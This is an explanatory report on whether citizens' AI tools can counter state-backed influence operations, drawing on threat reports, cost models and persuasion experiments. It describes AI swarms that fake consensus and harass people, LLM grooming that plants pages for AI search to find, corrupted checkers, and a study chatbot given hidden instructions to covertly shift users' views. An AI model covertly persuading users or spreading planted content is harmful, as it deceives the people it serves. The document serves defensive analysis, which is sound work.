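# Can AI tools for ordinary citizens counter state-scale influence operations?

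## Influence operations and the tools offered to citizens

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to change what a population believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Its operator may be a state body, a hired contractor or a proxy. Governments used forged letters, planted newspaper stories and front organisations long before the internet, and operators still use all three. Since about 2023 they have also used generative AI to write, translate and illustrate their material. Ordinary people have AI tools too, such as chatbots that check a claim, records that show where a photograph came from, and warnings about manipulation. It is unclear whether such tools can cancel out the work of a well-funded state. The answer depends partly on which steps of an operation each tool can affect.

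### What counts as an influence operation

The definition of an influence operation does not require the content to be false. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and published them through DCLeaks, a front it passed off as an offshoot of WikiLeaks. The deception was about who published the emails. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) analyze this case step by step, along with two others, in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but includes hidden intentions as well as hidden identity.

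Open propaganda, unlike an influence operation, does not hide its source. When Russia's RT or China's CGTN broadcasts under its own name, viewers who distrust the government behind it can discount what it says. The same material becomes part of an influence operation when someone conceals where it came from. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the analysis firm Graphika, describes a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, very likely located in China, that published AI-made summaries and translations of CGTN articles while obscuring their origin. Some of the thumbnails still showed the CGTN logo.

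Ordinary campaigning, like an influence operation, is coordinated and can be misleading or worse. But a party or trade union that campaigns under its own name can be held to account for what it publishes. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish ordinary campaigns from influence operations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) concedes that genuine grassroots movements also act in sudden bursts, so a detector that looks for coordination will sometimes flag real citizens.

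Someone who reposts a forged document believing it is real has made a mistake, but isn't running an influence operation, because they have no intent to deceive. Operators still depend on such people and sometimes employ them. A Russian group that ran a fake research institute in Latin America apparently had local staff who did their research in good faith.

Nimmo and Hutchins complain that the field's vocabulary is muddled, with "disinformation", "information operations" and "influence operations" often used interchangeably. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), prefers "foreign information manipulation and interference", which is narrower than "influence operations" because the meddling has to be foreign, but wider because it includes some open propaganda. Of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the EEAS's cases for 2025, 9.5% were official or state-controlled outlets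 and the rest were covert. Its totals are therefore not a count of influence operations in the sense used here.

### The stages of an operation

Nimmo and Hutchins based their model on cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handled. The model has ten phases, which they call a kill chain, a computer security term for the sequence of steps an attack has to complete. They argue that blocking any one step makes at least part of the operation fail. The ten phases can be condensed to six without much loss: choosing a target, making content, building false identities and outlets, spreading, amplifying, and adapting to the response. Real operators skip steps and change the order. Nimmo and Hutchins themselves put acquiring accounts first, reasoning that an operator will probably need an account before it can study anyone on social media.

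Influence operations usually build on quarrels that already exist. Specific events, especially elections and breaking news, triggered nearly half of the incidents that EEAS recorded in 2025. Russian channels exploited the issue of immigration during that year's German election campaign and hostility to refugees in Poland. A language model can help plan such an operation. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, with lines of attack that included immigration, living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, so the refusal seems to have hindered the operator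 very little.

AI has most visibly changed how influence operations make content, because one model can write in dozens of languages and other generators supply pictures and cloned voices. A Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the same operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, had expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, more persuasive and harder to discover. The lower cost came first. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found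 the quality mostly low as of late 2025, and one Russian-linked operation, CopyCop, had published articles that still contained its instructions to the model.

Content also needs an apparent source. An operator can imitate a real one, as the Russian operation Doppelgänger did with copies of the *Washington Post* and Fox News websites, or invent one. AI supplies the faces, logos and page designs, but operators don't need it for the rest. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, presented itself as an expert community in Israel and published a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles it examined under the names of the institute's experts were copied from elsewhere online; one, on migration, was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site.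 CopyCop posed in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili as fact-checking organisations, the kind of source a doubtful reader might look for.

Spreading means getting the material in front of people outside the operation. Some operators barely try. One Russian operation posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Others buy advertisements, use popular hashtags or send articles to real editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that an Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, and that OpenAI's investigators judged that stories planted in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. Part of AI's contribution at this stage is writing code. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators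 who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically and manage their interactions there.

Amplification makes the material look popular. In the operation researchers call Overload, accounts known as "seeders" post the content and others known as "amplifiers" reshare it. The aim is synthetic consensus, a false impression that many independent people hold a view. Identical wording used to give such accounts away, but a language model can word each comment differently. The Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which accounts apparently scattered around the world then posted as their own.

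After the removals and official denials, the operator adapts. When Meta blocked Doppelgänger's first set of web addresses, the operation created hundreds of new ones. The operator of the Takaichi campaign reported that platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts within days. By November, accounts with the same cartoons were using a reworded hashtag in more natural Japanese. AI's documented role at this stage is largely clerical, with operators using ChatGPT to tidy progress reports to their superiors. Schroeder and colleagues forecast a much larger role for AI swarms, sets of AI-run accounts that would test and revise their own messages.

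Most of this evidence about AI comes from OpenAI, which can see only what operators do with its own products. The user in the Takaichi case also described using DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that an operator can run on its own machines, where OpenAI cannot observe their use.

### An invented example: the forged ministry letter

The following case is invented, but every step in it has a parallel in the cases above. During a cold week in January, a website called the *Harbour Courier* publishes a scanned letter under the headline "Ministry to cut home heating to pay for weapons". The letter bears the Ministry of Energy's crest, a reference number and a deputy minister's signature. It orders heating companies to prepare to reduce supply to households by a third, so that the state can sell the gas and send arms to a neighbour at war. A contractor working for a hostile government forged the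 letter, using a language model to write the text and an image generator to add the stamp and the creases.

Twelve accounts post a picture of the letter within the same hour, each with a link to the *Courier*. About 400 others repost it and comment. By evening a town councillor, who believes it, has shared it too.

| What a reader sees | What the reader cannot see |
|---|---|
| A scanned official letter with crest, number and signature | The ministry's register contains no letter with that number |
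| A local news site with weather, sport and a staff page | The site is ten weeks old, its staff do not exist, and its other articles are rewrites of real ones |
| A post by someone who seems to live two streets away | The contractor's employees run that account and the 400 others |
| Hundreds of angry comments, each worded differently | A language model wrote the comments in batches |
| A councillor's repost | The councillor found the letter in a feed and asked nobody about it |
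| No denial from the ministry | The press office has not yet heard of the letter |

A determined reader can check some of the right-hand column. They can phone the ministry, and public records usually show when somebody registered a web address. Common control of the accounts is harder to establish. Nimmo and Hutchins observe that technology companies tend to see the infrastructure behind an operation, such as internet addresses and login details, while independent researchers tend to see its behaviour across many platforms. A reader at home sees neither the infrastructure nor the behaviour across platforms.

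In the nearest real case, CyberScoop reported that the Russian group released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a state water company employee seemed to reveal that the government was about to shut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied this.

### Three families of tools

A reader who doubts the letter can paste it into a chatbot and ask whether the ministry sent it. A chatbot used this way is an AI checker. It checks one claim at a time, after the content has spread, and only when somebody thinks to ask.

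The chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. Training sets billions of numerical values, which the program uses to write its reply one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far. It does not look anything up in a store of documents, and its training ends on a particular date, so a model working alone has no information about a letter that appeared this morning. It can judge only whether the letter is plausible, such as whether the ministry has such powers and whether the style fits, and the forger's own model was good at getting those features right.

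For this reason many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The model or the software around it turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the software gives the model passages from some of them along with the question. The model then uses this material to write its answer, usually with links. If the ministry issued a denial an hour ago, the answer can include it. But in the first hours after publication, the search is quite likely to return only the *Harbour Courier* and sites that copied it, which leaves the model with only the forger's account. Specialists call a subject on which few reliable pages exist a data void. Operators can also create pages for AI systems to find, a practice known as LLM grooming.

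Provenance tools examine a media file for evidence of where it came from and how it was altered, rather than checking the claim it makes. This evidence comes in two main forms. Content Credentials are signed records of origin and editing, attached to a file under an industry standard named C2PA. A person can open the file in a viewer to see who signed it and what changed afterwards. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts into its output so that a detector can recognise it later. Both apply to the second stage, the making of content, and credentials also make it harder to impersonate a source that habitually signs its work. In the example, the reader has a picture of a scan, which probably carries no record. That absence means little unless the ministry signs every letter it releases. A detector might find a watermark in the stamp if the contractor's image generator adds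 one. Neither tool would have helped much against the Burke Institute, because people wrote the articles it stole.

Persuasion defenses target the reader's own reaction. Some are short lessons or games that teach common manipulation tricks in advance. Others work at the moment of contact, such as a label on a post or a warden, a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user of manipulation. These defenses apply to the spreading and amplifying stages, when repetition and apparent agreement influence readers. In the heating case, a label would fit better, because a warden would be of little use unless one of the 400 accounts started to argue with the reader directly. Schroeder and colleagues propose "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm, let users hide them or push them down the feed, and give a short explanation alongside. They address the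 proposal to platforms, which hold the data needed to detect swarms. Citizens could switch on a shield that a platform offers, but they could hardly build one themselves. Schroeder and colleagues also admit that swarms could corrupt the shared user feedback by approving their own propaganda and reporting honest opponents.

No tool in the three families affects the operator's choice of target or prevents the operator from adapting. EEAS assigns that work to sanctions, police and regulators, which can freeze a contractor's money or seize its servers. The kill chain model was also made for investigators and platforms. A platform that removes the 400 accounts breaks a link in the chain for everyone who would have seen their posts. A citizen's tool acts on a single exposure, meaning one person's encounter with one piece of the operation's content. A reader who checks the letter and rejects it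 does not affect the accounts, the website or the contractor's budget.

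## What it would take to offset a state's advantage

The contractor who forged the ministry letter can tolerate losing one reader, but many rejections together might work as a defense. Whether they do depends on how much effort each rejection takes and how easily the contractor can find other readers. Security scholars have studied a similar problem about armies since the 1970s, which they call the offense-defense balance.

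### The offense-defense balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the term "offense-defense balance" in its loosest form in 1978, to mean the relative ease of attacking and defending. Later scholars turned it into a ratio of costs. In Sean Lynn-Jones's example, a state must spend $3 million to successfully attack a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defense, a balance of 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann proposed nearly the same ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were replying to critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. The criticism about measurement is stronger for propaganda, because it is clear whether an army holds a town, but a change in belief may be too small to detect and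 may have other causes.

For influence operations, the offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend or do to cancel a given effort by an operator, and how that changes as both sides gain resources. The second part of this definition comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), which points out that a fixed ratio such as 3:1 assumes that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which is often false. For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers half a country's border, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better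 if both sides had had twice the resources.

Their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks give the same pattern. As both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. In the cyberattack model, the two sides search the same software for flaws. Early on they find different ones, so the attacker has some that the defender missed. But the number of flaws is finite, and a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are enough to produce this pattern:

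- full cover at any one point stops the attack there;
- the defender can, at some price, cover every point fully;
- below that price, the attacker can find a gap;
- the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some of the points.

Missile defense probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average. If both sides fire ten times as much, the average rises to twenty.

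Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply this to propaganda, and they left phishing and similar tricks on people to future work. If each exposure is a point to defend, most citizens' tools are more like interceptors than a wall, since they handle one item at a time and work only some of the time. A navy can keep buying missiles, but people have only so many hours a day to look at posts, which limits exposures and favours the defender. The comparison matters for AI because Garfinkel and Dafoe expected part of its effect to come from increasing quantities, as an extra copy of a program costs very little. Operators can run more accounts and citizens can run more checks, and it is not obvious in advance which side this helps.

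### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows how much a tool has to achieve. Let R be the number of exposures to an operation's content, and s the average shift in belief per exposure. The operation's influence, I, is then

I = R × s

Now give people a tool. Let c be its coverage, the share of all exposures at which someone actually uses it, and e the tool effect, the proportion by which it reduces the shift when someone does. Influence falls to

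I′ = R × s × (1 − c × e)

To get back to the old level, the operator has to multiply its exposures by 1 / (1 − c × e).

Suppose the heating letter gets 200,000 exposures, and each lowers trust in the ministry by an average of half a point on a 100-point scale. If readers check the letter in one exposure out of ten, and each check halves the drop in trust, the letter's influence falls by 5%. The contractor can make up the loss with about 10,500 more exposures, while the 20,000 checks, at a minute each, take readers more than 330 hours. A label that appeared automatically could achieve the same 5% reduction with almost no effort from readers, so the balance depends on how much effort a tool takes to use as well as how well it works.

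| Coverage (c) | Tool effect (e) | Influence that remains | Exposures the operator needs to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% | 1.05 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 times |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% | 10 times |

These values are illustrative, not measured, but they show something like the effect of the wall. With a strong tool, going from 90% to full coverage nearly doubles the number of exposures the operator needs. A weak tool has a limited effect even if everyone uses it. If it only halves the shift, the operator needs just twice as many exposures.

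A language model makes it easy to double the number of posts, but not necessarily the number of exposures, because a post counts as an exposure only if someone sees it. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, that AI has made tailored messages cheaper to write but not cheaper to put in front of people.

### What the model leaves out

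In the formula, a person's hundredth exposure counts as much as the first, but advertising research suggests that returns diminish. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of brand advertising in which a 1% rise in spending lifted sales by only about 0.12% on average. If exposures worked the same way, an operator that had lost 25% of its influence would need about eleven times as many exposures to recover it, whereas the formula gives only a third more. The comparison is imperfect because sales are not beliefs, and an operator can look for new readers instead of repeating itself to the old ones. Repetition can also help the operator, because people in experiments are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. But Simon and Altay note that this effect disappears when people distrust the source, which would make a tool that identifies the source more useful than the formula implies.

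People also differ in what they see and how they react. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, according to Schroeder and colleagues. If those users never opened a tool and everyone else always used one, coverage would be only about 0.3. An operator that can tell who uses tools can target those who don't. And the people who check most may already be the hardest to fool, in which case a tool can have high coverage but prevent little.

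Resharing has the opposite effect. If the town councillor had checked the letter before passing it on, the councillor's followers would not have seen it there, and both R and s would have fallen.

Some harms do not involve persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues describe AI swarms that harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, and fact-checking the insults would not help much. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that some operators may be glad to be caught, because news of the manipulation makes people distrust whatever they read. This complicates the measurement of e, because a tool that made its users doubt everything would score well against false claims while also making them doubt true news. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries in which people were already too sceptical of true news.

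### Three standards of success

The least demanding standard is to protect the individual user. As with antivirus software, a person who runs every doubtful post through a good checker is better off even if nobody else does. The relevant measure is how much the tool helps with the posts that person sees.

Lowering the effect on the population is harder, because the reduction depends on the product c × e. A tool that removes 90% of the shift but operates at only one exposure in a hundred reduces influence by less than 1%. Averages can also mislead, because a small group of undecided voters may decide an election. A tool could protect most of the country and still miss the voters the operator wanted to influence.

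The third aim is to make campaigns not worth running. In the model, an operator that weighs costs against results stops when the influence it gains is worth less than what it spends. To stop a campaign worth twice its cost, c × e has to exceed 0.5. For one worth ten times its cost, it has to exceed 0.9. Modest tools could therefore stop a campaign worth only slightly more than it costs. Defenders can also raise the operator's costs. Schroeder and colleagues say that technical defenses should aim to make attacks more complex, more expensive and easier to discover, since foolproof prevention is out of reach. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain who often writes about defensive technology, makes a similar argument about biological attacks by a hostile AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that a high chance of even partial failure might discourage the attempt.

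Deterrence only works on an operator that cares about results, though. If a contractor's clients judge it by how many posts it publishes rather than how many minds it changes, it may continue however well the tools work.

### The argument that the tools suffice

The optimistic case is rarely set out step by step. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises:

1. The operator's advantage lies mainly in persuasive content.
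2. Citizens' tools make that content much less persuasive where people use them.
3. People do use the tools at a large share of exposures.
4. Operators cannot cheaply adapt.
5. The tools stay trustworthy.

If all five premises hold, citizens' tools can offset most of what a state gains from its resources. Protecting an individual user requires much less, roughly that the second and fifth premises hold and that the person uses the tool habitually.

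The first premise is about where the state's advantage comes from. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), a university statement on the work of Schroeder and colleagues, warns of synthetic consensus as well as false content. Many of the 400 accounts that commented on the heating letter might have posted only that families should not freeze. An AI checker would find nothing to correct in such a comment, but readers would be misled about how many people held that view, because one contractor wrote all the comments.

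Premises 2 and 3 supply e and c, and both premises must hold because the two numbers are multiplied. Disagreement about the fourth premise is usually over whether an operator can do anything besides post more. It could, for instance, switch from false claims to true but selective ones. Simon and Altay give the example of far-right politicians who use accurate stories about crimes by individual immigrants to support unfounded claims about immigrants in general. A tool that only checks facts would pass each story, so its effect would drop towards zero even though it was working correctly.

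The fifth premise is the only one whose failure can leave citizens worse off than if they had no tools. If an operator or an owner corrupts an AI checker, e can become negative. With coverage of 0.3 and an e of −0.5, the operation's influence rises by 15% without any additional posts.

### Three positions

Buterin is the best-known advocate of defensive technology. The title of his *d/acc* (2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority, mainly because central authorities are often a danger themselves. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. For information, he wants to avoid an elite that decides what is true for everyone. He praises Community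 Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

In response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI could talk people out of defending themselves, Buterin argues that each person should have the help of a somewhat weaker AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and analyses what they are being told. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for doubtful links and rumours on the user's phone. More recent proposals go further. Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, wants models personalised so closely that they emulate their user's own values, partly as a protection against other powerful models. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, argues against AI monoculture. Monoculture would weaken this kind of defence, because an operator that learns to fool one checker can fool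 every copy.

Buterin concedes that universal adoption is "a very difficult goal" on a short timescale, and suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and some people in companies may be enough. That might work against an attempt to mislead a cabinet, but it would do little about the heating letter, which is aimed at households. He also accepts that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up, so his argument depends on a "somewhat weaker" AI being good enough.

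Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, put platforms and institutions first. They hold that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so they want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated accounts, under outside audit, and ad markets and app stores to be able to drop platforms that refuse. They would also act against the private market in fake engagement and set up an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers and civil groups that would publish verified reports of incidents. Most of these measures are meant to reduce the model's R for everybody, including people who would never use a tool. They also see a place for user tools, such as the AI shields, but doubt that benign swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, partly because honest actors cannot use the same tactics.

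The problem with this position is that it relies on bodies that have reasons not to act, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from, politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading material, and a government could use a badly designed mandate against platforms it disliked. Buterin's worry about the centre is similar.

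Simon and Altay think both camps exaggerate the threat, at least to elections in democracies. In their view, the world already has more false content than people want, and AI only adds to the surplus. Attention and demand limit what an operation can achieve. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits what they already believe. Better fakes also make less difference than one might expect, they argue, since a poor video from the BBC will carry more weight than a perfect one from a stranger. On this view s is small, R is hard to raise, and the tools have little to offset. Simon and Altay worry that the attention given to AI distracts from older threats to democracy, such as voter disenfranchisement and attacks on journalists.

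They do allow that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in a data void, such as the heating letter's first few hours, although they see no clear reason why it would do better there than other content.

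## How far state campaigns move opinion, and what AI adds

Simon and Altay's doubts concern both quantities in the model, the number of exposures an operation gets (R) and how far each exposure shifts belief (s). Outsiders can rarely observe either, but they can count the posts, articles and accounts an operator produces. Many published figures on influence operations therefore measure output, which doesn't show whether anyone read the material or changed their mind because of it.

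### Output

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, publishes one of the fullest counts of influence incidents. It detected 540 in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels and some 43,000 recorded pieces of content. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It could not attribute the other 65%, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107 and Moldova with 94.

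Operators used AI in 147 of the incidents (27%), up from 41 the year before. Before the German election, for example, Russian accounts shared AI-generated images of an apocalyptic Germany overrun by crime.

EEAS warns that its sample is selective and may not represent overall activity or trends. Its analysts don't cover every region or language, and 88% of the content they recorded was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms. An operation run only in private messaging groups would hardly appear in these figures. The rise from 41 to 147 is too steep to dismiss, but some of it may reflect analysts getting better at spotting AI.

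*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) gives a clearer idea of what AI adds by comparing a single outlet before and after it adopted AI. The outlet, DCWeekly, was a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles. It then published more, and on a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed people articles from both periods, the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. So AI seems to have helped the operator publish more articles without making them less persuasive. But this is only one site, and its owners might have been planning to expand anyway.

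Operators also use models from companies other than OpenAI. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such material, but treats its influence on public opinion as an open question.

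EEAS doubts that the extra output achieves much. It found that operators were using AI to produce a steady stream of content, often without a clearly defined audience, and that much of it was poor. Average viewers could easily tell that the AI videos from two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, were fake, and few people engaged with them.

### Reach

Investigators often use the Breakout Scale to grade how far an operation has spread. Ben Nimmo published the six-category scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020 and later joined OpenAI, which uses it for its own cases. OpenAI's 2026 cases fall into five of the six categories.

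| Category | What investigators find | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | China-linked posts about tariffs (June) |
| 2 | It spreads to several communities on one platform, or to one community on several platforms | Iranian social media comments (October) |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms, and real users start to pick it up | The fake institute in Israel, at the lower end (August) |
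| 4 | It gets into established media | Iranian articles under invented names (October) |
| 5 | Well-known people repeat it to their own audiences | The Russian front center in Latin America (October) |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence | None |

High grades are unusual. None of the five operations covered in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) scored above 2, and Johnson of CyberScoop (2026) reports that few of OpenAI's cases since then have.

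A grade records the furthest point the content reached, which is not the same as R. One article in an established newspaper can raise an operation to Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. Investigators also treat fact-checks and official denials as signs of breakout, so a government that denies a rumour may help raise the operation's grade.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the June cases, which reached almost nobody. One group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial government clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. Another posted comments and cartoons about American tariffs, and most of these posts drew little or no visible response. The first group had few readers despite its planning. One of its work reports discussed Facebook's advertising tools and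 recommendation system, and advised building accounts around everyday life before using them for politics.

The International Burke Institute did only a little better. Its social media posts usually got few views and its official accounts had few subscribers, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to OpenAI. To look authoritative, the institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among the experts on its website, along with people who had died before it was founded. One listed author learned of the site only when Fortune (2026) called for comment. At least three others were current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had not heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute rejects the charge that it is a fake think tank.

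The Russian operation in Latin America got much further. It ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima a forged email from the education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, this was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5.

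People did most of the work in that operation. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. The center's local staff seem to have produced most of its research themselves. The internal reports are poor evidence of success because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

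The Iranian campaign's articles reached Category 4, while its batches of AI-generated comments reached only Category 2. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish the English in the articles and draft pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that this made the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. In this case, AI probably did increase reach by helping the operators get past editors.

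How many people read the articles is less clear. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people saw the articles, and Johnson reports that they often drew few comments or reactions. Bot Mutiny notes that one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

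View counts approximate R more closely. A Russian operation that OpenAI revisited in 2025 used an AI newsreader in videos about Africa. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 each. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. The associated X account had 172 followers.

Nimmo told reporters in 2024 that AI did not solve operators' main problem, which was distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). This is still mostly true two years later. The Iranian articles are a partial exception, though they too depended on outlets that already had readers.

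### Effect on belief

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a real operation is a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which took place before operators had language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the election year and compared their answers with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They also found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. Those users were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump.

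The result covers only one platform and leaves out the stolen emails, which reached the public largely through ordinary news coverage, so it does not show that the Russian effort as a whole had no effect. A survey of that size could also miss a small shift that would matter only in a very close election. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, reviewed the wider research on such campaigns and judged the evidence of their impact inconclusive and contested.

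Experiments with chatbots give much larger effects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which about 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and choosing the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments and using a larger model mattered less. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. That inaccuracy matters little to people running influence operations, who don't need their claims to be true.

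*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments that compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

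| Persuader | Average shift, in points, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for an average of eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, apparently because it could supply far more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

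The AI influenced behaviour as well as stated opinions. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

Social media comments are usually short, so an AI-run account arguing with strangers would probably lose much of its advantage over a skilled human. But it could still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, in many conversations at once and for very little money. This would save an enormous amount of labour if the strangers were willing to talk.

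### Why laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use

Researchers pay participants to read and reply, and in the first Hackenburg experiment of 2026 the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. On a social media feed, the operator's post competes with everything else on the screen, and most people can scroll past it in a second. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues called it a "critical bottleneck" that people might not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a study.

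Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' views. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the policy.

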